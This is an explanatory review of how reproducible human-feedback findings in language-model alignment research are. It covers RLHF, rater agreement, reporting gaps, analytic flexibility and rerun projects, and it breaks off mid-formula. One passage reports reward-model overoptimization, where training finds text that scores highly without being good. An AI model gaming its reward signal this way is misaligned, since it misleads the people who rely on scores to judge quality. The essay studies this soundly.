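# How reproducible are human feedback findings in language model alignment research?

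## How human feedback is used, and what psychology asks of a finding

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model on people's judgments of its answers. It suits goals that nobody can write down as a rule. For example, most people can say which of two summaries they prefer, though few can define a good summary. Developers also use such judgments to test finished models, so much of the evidence that a model has become more helpful, or that a training method works, depends on the choices of raters, the people paid or invited to judge model outputs. Papers also call them annotators, labelers or crowdworkers.

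In the 2010s, psychologists repeated studies from their own field and found that many published results did not replicate. The standards they adopted afterwards apply fairly directly to research with human raters, but alignment research uses raters' judgments differently, and that needs explaining first.

### From comparisons to a trained model

The usual example is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built it. The researchers started from GPT-3, a model that continues text, and hired about 40 contractors. The contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, some from customers and some they made up themselves, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. Then, for each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers.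 A ranking of K answers contains K(K-1)/2 pairwise comparisons (judgments of which of two answers to the same prompt is better), so four answers yield 6 comparisons and nine yield 36.

A reward model turns these orderings into scores. It is itself a language model, altered to output a single number for an answer instead of more text. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired contests. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, then

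P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(r_A - r_B)))

Equal scores give a 50% chance that a rater prefers A. If A scores 1 point higher, the chance is 1/(1 + 0.368), or 73%, and if A scores 2 points higher, it is 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the rater's choice. This penalty is about 0.31 if the chosen answer scored 1 point higher than the other answer, and 1.31 if it scored 1 point lower.

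Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the formula uses only the gap between two answers' scores, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. Two reward models can therefore agree about every comparison and still give the same answer scores of 3 and 13. Anyone repeating a study has to compare its predicted preferences with the original's, rather than the raw scores.

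The formula also gives each answer a single score for all raters. A 73% preference for A could mean that every rater picks A about 73% of the time, or that 73% of raters always pick A and the rest always pick B. The fitted gap between the scores is 1 in both cases, but in the second case a different mix of raters could change it substantially.

Next, the language model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The danger is that training finds text that scores well without being good, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. In the version that Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used, training maximizes

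R = r - β log(p_new/p_start)

where r is the reward model's score, p_new and p_start are the probabilities that the trained model and the starting model give to the answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Stiennon and colleagues trained summarization models with the penalty set at different strengths and asked raters to compare the results with human-written summaries. When a strong penalty kept optimization light, the summaries improved. As the penalty weakened, raters liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human preference. A rising reward score is therefore weak evidence that a model has improved, and people have to judge the result.

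Ideally, the people who evaluate a model supplied none of its training data. In the InstructGPT project, the same team of about 40 people produced the training comparisons and did the main evaluations. On prompts from customers who were absent from the training data, they preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time (its win rate), give or take 3 points. Their instructions were to put helpfulness first when supplying training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

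RLHF is now one part of post-training, the work that follows a model's initial training on text. Lambert describes post-training as a mix of imitation, preference training and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Preference training mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify. These qualities have no correct answers to check against, so a researcher who doubts a finding about them can do little except ask more people.

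### Three kinds of finding

Some findings are simply about what raters prefer. For example, Stiennon and colleagues report that their raters preferred the first three sentences of a news article to its reference summary in a standard dataset. To repeat this, a researcher gives the same items (an item is one thing to judge, usually a prompt with one or two answers) to new raters with the same instructions, and counts again. The finding is reproduced if the new raters lean the same way by a similar margin, even if their choices don't match on every item. The instructions are part of the design. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) describe the wording of instructions as another arbitrary choice, besides the selection of raters, and they knew of no public research on its effects.

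Claims that training against a reward model improves a language model by some amount take more work and computation to check. In the summarization project, raters preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on feedback, to the human-written references 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. A full repetition would collect new comparisons, fit a new reward model, train the language model again and have raters judge the outputs. It would succeed if the gain was roughly its original size. Few teams will do this lightly, because Stiennon and colleagues used 64,832 comparisons and thousands of hours of rater time, and the reinforcement learning run for their larger model took about 320 GPU-days (equivalent to one graphics processor running for 320 days).

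Partial checks are easier to run. Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested each model on the group left out. The reward models predicted the choices of unseen raters 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for raters whose data they had trained on. This small drop suggests that the reward models had learned something the raters shared. But the experiment didn't test whether language models trained against each of the five reward models would have improved by the same amount.

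Human evaluations compare finished systems and involve no training. Repeating one means keeping the same systems and prompts but recruiting new raters. At a minimum, the same system should win again, and ideally the two win rates should differ by no more than chance would explain. Ouyang and colleagues came close to such a repetition when they hired a second set of raters who had produced no training data. These raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original team, which is decent evidence that the result was not peculiar to those 40 people. However, the same laboratory hired both groups through the same two channels, and the paper calls the experiment preliminary.

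### What counts as getting the same result

Machine learning researchers do not agree on the words for any of this. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, reviewed 101 papers and found "repeatability", "reproducibility" and "replicability" in use interchangeably. The definitions they build on, from the Association for Computing Machinery, reserve "reproducibility" for a different team getting the same result from the original code and data. Psychologists mean something more demanding, in which the data are new. Their sense is the useful one for human feedback, and two terms need keeping apart:

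- A study is repeatable if others have enough information to run it again with the same design. For a human evaluation, that means the prompts, the model outputs, the instructions, the way the researchers recruited raters, and the analysis.
- A result is reproducible if it comes out the same, in scores or at least in conclusions, when someone does run the study again.

A perfectly documented study can have a result that disappears when the study is repeated. Sound results from studies described too poorly to repeat are probably common too, but nobody can tell them apart from unsound ones.

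A rerun is a new study with the original design and new raters. Psychologists call it a direct replication, which the Open Science Collaboration (2015), in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, defines as an attempt to recreate the conditions thought sufficient for the original finding. Recalculating the win rate from the stored judgments with the original code is a much weaker test. It can expose a bug or a misprinted number, but it can't show how other raters would have judged. Only 4% of the papers that Raff and colleagues reviewed focused mainly on label quality, which includes whether a labeling process gives the same labels over time.

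Inter-rater agreement, which many papers report as a sign of quality, is how often different raters give the same judgment on the same item. It differs from both test-retest consistency and reproducibility. Casper and colleagues write a piece of feedback as y = f(H, x, ε), where H is the human, x is the example, and ε is random noise. Asking one rater the same thing at two different times, which measures test-retest consistency, mostly varies the noise. Agreement between raters depends on both the noise and differences between people. A rerun draws a new set of people and new noise, and tests whether the overall result is the same.

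Survey results can be very stable even when individual people often disagree. Suppose that 60% of a population prefers answer A and 40% prefers B. Two people picked at random will agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), barely more than the 50% expected if they each chose by coin flip. Yet repeated surveys of 1,000 randomly chosen people will put A's share within about 3 points of 60% about 95% of the time.

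High agreement can also mislead, because researchers can produce it by training raters. Stiennon and colleagues gave their raters detailed instructions and regular feedback, and monitored how often the raters' choices matched the researchers' own. The raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues took these steps because raters in an earlier OpenAI project, by Ziegler and colleagues, had favored summaries copied largely from the source text. Those raters thought the summaries were good, but the researchers thought they were fairly poor. So a group of raters can hold a steady preference that another group would reject, and a rerun with similar raters and the same instructions will reproduce that preference.

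The same is true of confounds. The summarization models had learned to write longer summaries, and at the larger model size, length accounted for about a third of the advantage of feedback training over imitation. A rerun would reproduce the whole advantage, including the third due to length. Reproducibility is therefore a minimum requirement, because a result can be reproducible even when its explanation is wrong.

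### The replication crisis

Psychologists' doubts peaked when the Open Science Collaboration, a group of 270 researchers, repeated 100 studies that three leading journals had published in 2008. The group obtained the original materials where it could, asked the original researchers to review each plan, and registered the plans publicly before collecting data. 97% of the original studies had reported a statistically significant result, meaning one that would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no effect, compared with 36% of the replications. The average effect halved, from a correlation of 0.40 to 0.20.

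The replications had an average power of 92% to detect the effects as originally reported, so small samples do not explain the failures to replicate. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a stated size if the effect exists. If the original effects had all been real and as large as reported, about nine in ten should have replicated.

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports on a later, larger project to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers. The papers appeared in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018, in fields from economics to education. Of the 274 claims, 55.1% replicated, meaning that the new result was statistically significant and showed the original pattern. Counted by paper, the figure was 49.3%. The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

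The half of the findings that failed to replicate are not necessarily false. No replication is exact, and a difference that looked unimportant may have mattered. Effect sizes were also certain to shrink somewhat, because the project selected only positive results, which overestimate effects more often than they underestimate them. The replication rate also depends on how success is defined, and ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across 13 definitions.

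That last point also applies to win rates. Suppose an original study reports that raters prefer system A 60% of the time, and a rerun with 2,000 independent comparisons finds 54%, with a margin of error of about 2 points. Raters still clearly prefer A, so the rerun reproduces the original conclusion. It does not reproduce the size of the effect, because 60% lies well outside the interval. Whether this counts as success depends on the original claim, and it is much better to settle the question before seeing the rerun's result.

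Psychology's replication rates carry over less well. They come from a literature full of modest effects, and the Open Science Collaboration found that the strength of the original evidence predicted replication success better than the teams' characteristics did. An 85% win rate with a margin of error of 3 points is strong evidence, and a rerun with similar raters would be very unlikely to reverse it. A new training method that wins 53% of comparisons against last year's method is much more like the results that failed to replicate in psychology.

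Explanations for the failures center on small samples, unreliable measures, journals' preference for positive results, and researchers' freedom to try several analyses and report the one that worked. The standards that psychologists now ask of each other answer these causes:

- Adequate power. Small studies miss real effects, and the small studies that do reach significance tend to exaggerate.
- Disclosed choices. Analytic flexibility is the room researchers have to choose exclusions, measures, comparisons and stopping points after seeing the data. Readers can discount for it only if they know which choices the researchers made.
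- Shared materials, including the raw data, so that others can run the study again without guessing.
- Preregistration, a public and dated commitment to hypotheses, methods and analysis before the data come in.
- Reruns, preferably by people with nothing riding on the outcome.

### The first proposals for alignment

The argument that alignment research needs this kind of care goes back at least to Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. Alignment here means getting AI systems to do reliably what people want. If developers plan to learn what people want by asking them, they reasoned, some of the uncertainty lies in the people, and machine learning can't remove it. Different wordings may interact with different biases, so "Do you prefer A or B?" may get a worse answer than the same question asked in light of a particular argument. People also differ in how well they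 judge, and training may or may not help. Irving and Askell proposed experiments to find out, some without AI.

Their main example was debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person decides which one was more truthful. They tried it informally with human experts as the debaters. In one trial, on a question in theoretical computer science, a lay judge picked the liar because the judge had misunderstood the question and the honest debater had no way of noticing. In the next trial, judges could ask questions throughout, and all of them judged correctly. Two informal trials are weak evidence about debate, but they show how much a verdict may depend on a procedural detail that a short methods section could easily omit.

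Irving and Askell worried mostly about whether people can judge correctly, rather than whether a result would replicate, but they also raised statistical concerns. They wanted enough questions, judges and debaters to reach statistical significance, noted that testing many variants of a scheme makes this harder, and thought a full program might need thousands to tens of thousands of people. The error they feared most was concluding from an experiment that an alignment scheme is sound when it is not. When they announced the paper, they wrote that OpenAI, where both worked, was starting the research and hiring full-time social scientists for it.

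In *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback*, Hagendorff and Fabi (2023) examined the summarization experiments as a psychologist might review a colleague's design. They note that raters paid per summary may hurry and miss errors, and may favor longer summaries. Even the researchers agreed with each other in only 60% of cases in the project by Ziegler and colleagues and 73% in the one by Stiennon and colleagues. Hagendorff and Fabi also give little weight to a reported 95% agreement after discussion, because conformity experiments since the 1930s show that groups can converge without becoming more accurate.

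As remedies, they recommend that researchers first settle on clear criteria (for summaries they suggest accuracy, coverage, condensation and fluency) and have raters use a six-point scale, so that they can't avoid a judgment by choosing a midpoint. Raters should then complete at least ten practice trials with feedback, and begin the real task only once their scores are close to the experts'. During the task, researchers should check quality with summaries that experts have already scored, and discard the data of raters whose scores differ too much from the experts'. The experts should get the same training, and must reach a set level of agreement with each other before anyone uses their scores as a standard.

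Most of these measures would make a study easier to repeat, provided that the researchers publish the criteria, practice items and cut-offs. Some also give researchers more choices to make. What counts as "too far" is a judgment call, and a team that sets the limit after seeing the ratings has the flexibility that psychologists learned to distrust. Hagendorff and Fabi propose these measures without an experiment to show that they make results replicate more often.

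They also preferred a few well-selected raters, each judging many summaries, to a large crowd. Ideally the raters would write for a living or, failing that, pass a language test. This is sensible for catching factual errors but risky for reproducibility, because a finding based on a few people reflects whatever is peculiar to them, and more judgments from the same people will not average that out. The InstructGPT data also give some reason to doubt that selecting raters makes them more consistent. Raters who had passed OpenAI's screening test agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while the second group, who took no such test, agreed 77.3% of the time.

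## What published studies leave out, and the choices they leave open

Nobody can rerun a study without knowing what the original team did. In *Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) checked how many papers reporting human evaluations in natural language processing (NLP) contain that information. NLP researchers build and study systems for handling language, and they have long used people to judge machine-written text.

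### An audit of human evaluations

The audit started with 177 papers that contained the phrases "human evaluation" and "participants", all published since 2018 in two of the field's main venues, the ACL conference and the journal TACL. Belz and colleagues narrowed these to 116. They removed papers that reported no new human evaluation of a system's outputs, and 15 others that few teams could repeat because the work would require more than about $2,000 for raters, following people over a long period, or specialists such as doctors.

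The team then tried to establish 22 basic facts about each experiment, such as how many raters took part and whether they had instructions. Public information was enough for just 5% of the papers, so the team contacted authors for all 116. They tally the replies in a companion paper, *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (2023). For 71 papers, the team never got an answer, even after reminders. For the other 45, authors could not supply the outputs or the rating form in 16 cases and stopped corresponding in eight, and one paper turned out to report a different kind of study. That left 20 papers, or 17%, which Belz and colleagues round to "about 20%". Only 15 of these contained an experiment for which the team could establish all 22 facts.

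The 5% figure is imprecise. To check it, the team drew 20 papers at random from a wider pool of 631 and looked for the outputs that raters saw and the form they filled in. The team found both for one paper. That result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from well under 1% to about 25%, so the estimate depends mostly on the original 116 papers, which make a rate much above 10% unlikely.

The 20 random papers contained 26 experiments. The table compares what the team could learn about them from public sources with what it could learn about the 28 experiments whose authors helped.

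| Detail | Clear from public information (of 26) | Clear with the authors' help (of 28) |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset, language and task | 26 | 28 |
| Total number of items | 22 | 26 |
| Number of raters per item | 19 | 28 |
| Total number of raters | 14 | 23 |
| Type of rater (student, crowdworker, etc.) | 14 | 26 |
| Whether raters saw definitions of the criteria | 5 | 25 |
| Whether raters had instructions or worked examples | 3 | 23 |
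| Whether raters did practice items | 2 | 24 |
| Whether raters had a training session | 1 | 24 |

The columns come from different experiments, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is large. Papers nearly always describe the system and the data, but mostly omit what happened to the people who took part.

If a paper doesn't mention training its raters, it probably didn't train them, since none of the 28 experiments included an explicit training session and only one included practice. It is much less safe to assume that raters received no instructions because a paper doesn't mention any. Eight of the 28 experiments gave raters more than perfunctory instructions, 15 did not, and five remained unclear even after the authors replied. The label "expert" can also mislead. When Belz and colleagues asked about raters whom some papers had described as experts, they learned that the raters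 were graduate students or colleagues.

It is uncertain how far this applies to alignment research. The audit would have missed most of the relevant papers, which usually use the terms "labelers" or "crowdworkers" rather than "participants", and the cost limit would have excluded the larger RLHF projects. The neighboring field of human-AI interaction looks no better, though the evidence is only one reader's impression. Collins (2025), in *Why I don’t trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, reports that fewer than 10% of the hundreds of papers he had read had data in an open repository. About 20% of his emails asking authors for materials got them within a day, and most of the rest got no response.

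### Flaws that only the files reveal

Belz and colleagues wanted the 28 experiments as candidates for a coordinated set of reruns, and selected six. Preparing these meant going through the original files and code, where they kept finding problems, including:

- published figures that made some systems look better or worse than the raters had judged them
- a total number of items that did not match the files
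- a randomization step that failed, so that raters did not see the items in random order as intended
- raters who had supposedly done equal amounts of work but had in fact done very different amounts
- attention checks on some raters and not others, after which the researchers barred those who failed but kept their earlier judgments
- a method of combining judgments that chose a preferred rater instead of taking an average.

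Five of the six experiments had at least one of these flaws, and the researchers were still finding more. The following year, *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP* (Thomson, Reiter and Belz, 2024) reported flaws in every experiment selected for the study. The additional flaws included coding errors, which in one case loaded the wrong system outputs for raters to judge, and ad hoc exclusion of participants and responses.

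Failed randomization may only add noise, or it may favor the outputs that raters saw while they were fresh. Loading the wrong outputs is much worse, because the published score then belongs to a system nobody meant to test, and a careful rerun with the right outputs would measure a different system. Ad hoc exclusions are harder to assess, because they can unintentionally push a result in the direction the researcher hopes for.

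A handful of experiments can't establish how common such errors are. But these came from researchers who had kept their files and were willing to share them, and it would be surprising if those who never replied had been more careful. The catalogs don't show how often correcting a flaw would change which system wins.

### What alignment papers disclose

The best-known alignment papers do considerably better than the typical paper in the audit, partly because they have long appendices. Besides the summarization and InstructGPT projects, examples include *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022), which describes how Anthropic trained an early chat assistant, and *Llama 2* (Touvron et al., 2023), which describes the chat models Meta released that year.

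| Paper | Raters | Training comparisons | Agreement | Uncertainty | Exclusion rules | Individual judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | At least 21 (those who answered a survey) | 64,832 | 72% between raters, 73–77% between raters and researchers | One standard error | Unspecified minimum for speed and agreement; lowest performers dismissed | Released, with a code for each rater |
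| Bai and colleagues | About 20 people supplied some 80% of the data | About 162,000 | About 63% between raters and researchers | A warning that the headline comparison with human writers may not be representative | Spot checks of raters' writing; ties and weakest preferences dropped | Released, without rater codes |
| Ouyang and colleagues | About 40 | Not stated; 33,207 prompts with 4 to 9 ranked answers | 72.6% between training raters, 77.3% between a second group | 95% intervals | Screening test with soft cut-offs; final choice subjective | Not released |
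| Touvron and colleagues | Not stated | 1,418,091 | 0.37 to 0.55 on a chance-corrected scale | 95% intervals | Entry tests for raters | Not released |

The number of comparisons for InstructGPT must be between about 200,000 (if every prompt had four answers) and 1.2 million (if every prompt had nine). The comparisons are far from independent, since all those for a given prompt come from one person's ranking. Ouyang and colleagues found that treating them as separate data points made the reward model overfit.

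The agreement figures can't be ranked against each other. Touvron and colleagues use a statistic that is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance, while the others report raw percentages, for which chance is 50%. Agreement also depends on which items are compared. In the summarization project, it ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. The paper features a figure of 77% for agreement between raters and researchers, which covers only comparisons between summaries from the same model. These were chosen because the researchers had judged more of them than of any other kind. The estimate for the whole training set is 73%. All these figures leave out comparisons where someone expressed indifference, and presumably people would often have disagreed on those.

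Error bars can also mislead because papers define them differently. Stiennon and colleagues use one standard error, while Ouyang and colleagues use 95% intervals, which are about twice as wide for the same data. Ouyang and colleagues compare their raters' agreement of 72.6% ± 1.5 points with the earlier researchers' 73% ± 4 points, but the two margins probably mean different things. If the older margin is one standard error, the 95% interval would be roughly 73% ± 8 points.

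Released judgments are only as useful as the study's design allows. Both OpenAI teams usually had one rater per comparison, to get more comparisons for the money, so for most items the data can't show whether a second person would have agreed. Stiennon and colleagues did draw 10–20% of each rater's questions from a shared pool, and their rater codes let others look for individual habits. Anthropic's data contain only a chosen and a rejected text for each comparison, so they don't allow this. A more recent NVIDIA dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang and colleagues, 2025), goes further than any of the four. It covers more than 40,000 pairs of answers and includes several raters' separate scores for a pair, with their written reasons.

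Rater selection is the hardest thing to copy. Ouyang and colleagues give their cut-offs, which were 75% agreement with researchers on both flagging sensitive text and comparing answers, and a score of 6 out of 7 for the candidates' own writing. But these were soft limits, and the team made the final choice subjectively. Anthropic's team picked raters by judging the sophistication and variety of their conversations by eye. It also reports that the mix of raters changed during the project. A careful team could follow either description and still choose quite different raters.

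Changes in the raters or their expectations may already have affected a result. Bai and colleagues note that their human comparisons showed a smaller gap between models than an earlier Anthropic paper had found for similar models. They think the main cause was a change in how they sampled the models' text, but they also suggest that the raters had changed, or had come to expect more after weeks of talking to better models. They could not separate these explanations.

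### Analytic flexibility in rater studies

A full account of what a team did still omits the analyses it tried and dropped. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, used simulation to show why this matters. They generated thousands of experiments from random numbers, with 20 people per condition and no real effect, so that an honest test should have given a significant result 5% of the time. Then they allowed an imaginary researcher some freedom:

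- Choosing between two related outcome measures, or their average, raised the false-positive rate to 9.5%.
- Adding ten people per condition whenever the first result fell short raised it to 7.7%.
- Adjusting for gender, or testing whether the effect depended on it, raised it to 11.7%.
- Running three conditions and reporting whichever comparison worked raised it to 12.6%.

A researcher with all four freedoms got a significant result 60.7% of the time. The three psychologists also used similar methods on real students and got the false result that listening to a Beatles song had made them about a year and a half younger. None of this requires dishonesty. A reasonable researcher could defend each choice, and someone who makes it after seeing the data may sincerely believe it was the obvious one.

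Rater studies involve similar choices, and excluding raters is probably the easiest to abuse by accident. Suppose ten raters make 50 comparisons each, and system A wins 260 of the 500, or 52%, which is well within the range of chance. Two of the raters chose A only 20 times each. If the researchers decide that these two weren't paying attention and exclude them, A's record becomes 220 out of 400, or 55%, which is just significant at the 5% level. A rule that removes raters for disagreeing with the majority always moves the result further toward whatever the majority preferred.

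Ties leave about as much room for choice. If raters prefer A 400 times, prefer B 320 times and can't decide 280 times, A's win rate is 55.6% with ties removed and 54% with each tie counted as half a win. A "wins or ties" 68% of the time, but B does so 60% of the time. All of these summaries are legitimate as long as readers know which one they are getting. Removing weak preferences as well, as Bai and colleagues did for their training data, makes raters look more decisive than they were.

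Correcting for length can greatly reduce a measured preference. In the summarization project, raters gave the first three sentences of news articles an average of 6.23 out of 7 and the reference summaries 5.54, but the three-sentence extracts were about 50% longer. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that the extracts would have scored 5.68 at the references' length, which removes four-fifths of their advantage. They also found that 20 of 143 comparisons, those where raters favored the extract by 3 points or more, had a large influence on the result. Excluding those 20 would have raised the references' relative score by about 0.5 points. A team that made both adjustments might well have reported the opposite preference.

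In this case the researchers reread the 20 comparisons and kept them. The reference summary had omitted a key point in 13 of them and contained information that was not in the article in 10, so the raters had good reasons for their judgments. But a team that disliked the result could have excluded the same comparisons as outliers, and few readers would have objected.

The choice of baseline and prompts matters just as much. InstructGPT's 85% win rate is against GPT-3 without a prompt prefix. When GPT-3 was given a prefix with examples that made it more likely to follow instructions, the figure fell to 71%. To find this prefix, two of Ouyang and colleagues each spent an hour looking for a good one, and the team used the reward model to choose the best. A longer search might have narrowed the gap further. The team also worried that prompts written for InstructGPT would disadvantage GPT-3, so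 they repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3 and found no significant change.

Researchers also choose which version of a trained model to evaluate. Stiennon and colleagues trained each reward model from 3 to 10 random starting points, because the starting point and the order of the data affected the outcome, and kept the version that did best on validation data. The articles they used for such decisions were not in the final human evaluations, so the selection did not inflate the reported win rates. However, repeating the work with a single starting point would produce a somewhat worse reward model on average. The team also had no systematic plan for which models' summaries to send to raters. It chose "what seemed best at the time in the spirit of exploratory research" and thought that a simpler, more systematic approach would probably give the same results.

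What raters are asked to judge also affects the data. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), which trains helpfulness and harmlessness separately, raters agreed 69.0% of the time about which answer was more helpful and 66.5% of the time about which was safer, but only 61.7% of the time when they gave one overall preference. Asking about many qualities raises the risk of false positives. Ouyang and colleagues had their raters record 12 things about each output. If a team tested 12 unrelated measures at the 5% level and no real differences existed, it would have a 46% chance of finding at least one significant difference (1 - 0.95¹²). Real measures overlap, so the true risk is lower, but it is still well above 5%. Ouyang and colleagues say that most of the measures they left out of their main results occurred too rarely to show significant differences. They also say they dropped a question about whether outputs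 were "potentially harmful" partway through, because it required too much guesswork about how people would use the text.

Readers know about most of these choices only because the teams, to their credit, described them. A paper that mentions none probably involved just as many.

### 2,430 versions of one experiment

In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) set out to show how far such choices can move a result when an experiment costs almost nothing to run. The paper lists the options available to researchers who treat language models as experimental subjects. They can change the model or its version, the prompt's wording, the randomness of the output, the treatment of refusals, the rules for turning text into data, and the statistical test. They can also run pilot studies without reporting them.

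The demonstration concerns anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift toward a number they have just seen. Vaccaro tested nine language models with three framings of the system prompt, three distances between the anchor and a plausible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, which gives 2,430 specifications. For each, Vaccaro computed an index that is 0 if the anchor has no effect and is typically between 0.3 and 0.6 in people. The results ranged from strongly negative, where the models moved away from the anchor, to above 1. A researcher could select specifications that show human-like anchoring, no anchoring or reverse anchoring, and could present the chosen result as consistent across three families of models.

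The experiment had no human raters, so it doesn't measure how unstable preference findings are. It also exaggerates the problem somewhat, even for language models. Most published studies would average over the five questions instead of reporting one, which would narrow the spread of results. Some of that spread may also reflect real differences in how models respond to anchors rather than arbitrary choices. Vaccaro calls the demonstration illustrative and takes no position on whether language models show anchoring.

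The concern applies more directly to evaluations that use a model judge, a language model that replaces human raters. A team can try 50 versions of the judging prompt in an afternoon. Human raters cost money and take time, which Vaccaro considers a natural limit on this kind of search. But this limits only data collection, not analysis. Once the judgments are in, a team can recompute a win rate without certain raters, ties or prompts at no extra cost.

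### Reporting the best of several variants

Luck can produce an apparent improvement even if every single test is sound. Suppose a team trains ten variants of a model, all exactly as good as the baseline, and has raters compare each variant with the baseline 500 times. Every true win rate is 50%. Chance scatters the measured rates around that value with a standard deviation of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) = 0.0224, or 2.24 percentage points.

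The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best variant will show a win rate of about 50 + 1.54 × 2.24 = 53.4%. There is also a 22% chance that at least one of the ten will look significantly better than the baseline.

If the team reports all ten results, readers can see that the winner is unremarkable. If it reports only the winner, they see a clean experiment with 500 comparisons and a modest, believable gain. The remedy is to collect 500 new comparisons for the winner alone, which will average 50%. Larger samples also help, but slowly. With 2,000 comparisons per variant, the best of the ten would still show 51.7%.

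This logic underlies a dispute about Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks language models from visitors' pairwise comparisons. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh and colleagues (2025) allege that the site let a few large companies test many variants in private and publish only the score they liked best. They counted 27 private variants from Meta leading up to the release of Llama 4.

The site's operators rejected the charge of unfairness. They said their policy on testing unreleased models had been public since 2024 and all developers were welcome to submit more models, so a company that tests more than its rivals has no opportunity that they lack. They also argued that it makes no sense to list scores for models the public can't use.

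Luck alone would probably have helped Meta only a little. The site reports scores on a scale borrowed from chess, where a lead of d points corresponds to a win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(-d/400)). If all 27 variants had been equally good and each had received, say, 3,000 votes, the luckiest would have shown a win rate of about 51.8%, or a lead of 13 points. A lead that small matters only where neighboring models are very close, and fresh votes after release would remove it.

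More likely, the variants really differed, and private testing let the company find the one that the site's visitors liked best. That advantage is statistically real, because new visitors with similar tastes would also prefer that variant. The objection is that the score then reflects how hard the company searched for something these visitors like, as well as how good its models are in general. The operators' reply addresses fairness between companies better than it addresses this objection. Readers who see one score can't account for the search if they don't know that 26 other variants existed, and publishing the number tested would reveal no trade secret worth protecting.

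### Whether missing details matter

Authors who leave out details of a study can cite page limits or commercial secrecy, and they can fairly add that a missing detail doesn't make a result wrong.

Page limits explain very little of the missing detail, because the audit also covered supplementary files and linked repositories, and reporting the number of raters takes only half a line. In the blog post *common flaws in nlp evaluation experiments*, Reiter (2024) attributes the flaws he and his colleagues found to a research culture that puts too little emphasis on carefully running and reporting experiments. He suggests that reviewers, at least at journals, should start asking for more. Research on evaluation methods has also focused more on other topics. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, reviewed 257 papers about evaluation published between 1981 and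 2024, and about 9% of them dealt with reporting, compared with 40% for the choice and validity of metrics.

Confidentiality justifies only some omissions. Some authors in commercial research groups told Belz and colleagues that they couldn't share details for business reasons. More often, the person who ran the experiment, usually a graduate student, had moved on, and the files were gone. OpenAI had a good reason not to publish the InstructGPT prompts, which came from customers. It did release the comparisons from its summarization project, which used public Reddit posts. Neither customers' privacy nor competition prevents a team from reporting how many raters took part, which judgments it excluded, and how many variants it tried.

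Releasing code and data, the usual remedy in machine learning, would fix only part of this problem. Vaccaro points out that others could then repeat the published analysis but would not see the ones the team discarded. To address this, Vaccaro proposes a registration template in which researchers disclose their pilot tests.

The last part of the defence is correct, and many of the evaluations that failed the audit are probably sound. The missing details matter most when the claimed gain is small. If a method wins 53% of comparisons, any one of the choices above could account for the whole effect, and so could chance if the method was the best of ten variants. Unless the paper rules out these explanations, such a result provides almost no evidence until somebody collects new judgments.

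## Reruns of human evaluations with new raters

The most direct test of a human evaluation is to run it again with other raters. ReproHum, a British-funded project with more than 20 partner laboratories, has rerun published evaluations of NLP systems. The audit of missing details was part of its preparation. The results appeared between 2023 and 2025 at ReproNLP, an annual event for such reruns. Most of the systems were tools such as summarizers and paraphrasers rather than chat assistants, but raters judged them much as they judge chat assistants, by scoring outputs or choosing between them.

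### How the laboratories worked

Belz and Thomson (2023), in *The 2023 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, report on six experiments from five papers in the first round. An "experiment" here means one quality, such as fluency, judged on one dataset. The project had chosen the six to vary in the number of raters, the difficulty of the judgments, and whether the raters were trained. A second round offered 21 other experiments.

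Two laboratories were to repeat each experiment. The project team supplied the original outputs and instructions, and the laboratories had to fill in a standard datasheet about the design before they started. They were not supposed to contact the original researchers or each other. In the first round, the team tried to copy every detail of the original. In the second, it abandoned this as infeasible, reasoning that a sound evaluation should be robust to minor differences. Where the original design was unclear, both laboratories used the same agreed solution.

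### Measuring how close two results are

Belz (2025), in *QRA++*, sets out the project's measures. The main one, CV*, describes how far the scores of a single system are spread across studies:

CV* = 100 × (1 + 1/(4n)) × s*/m

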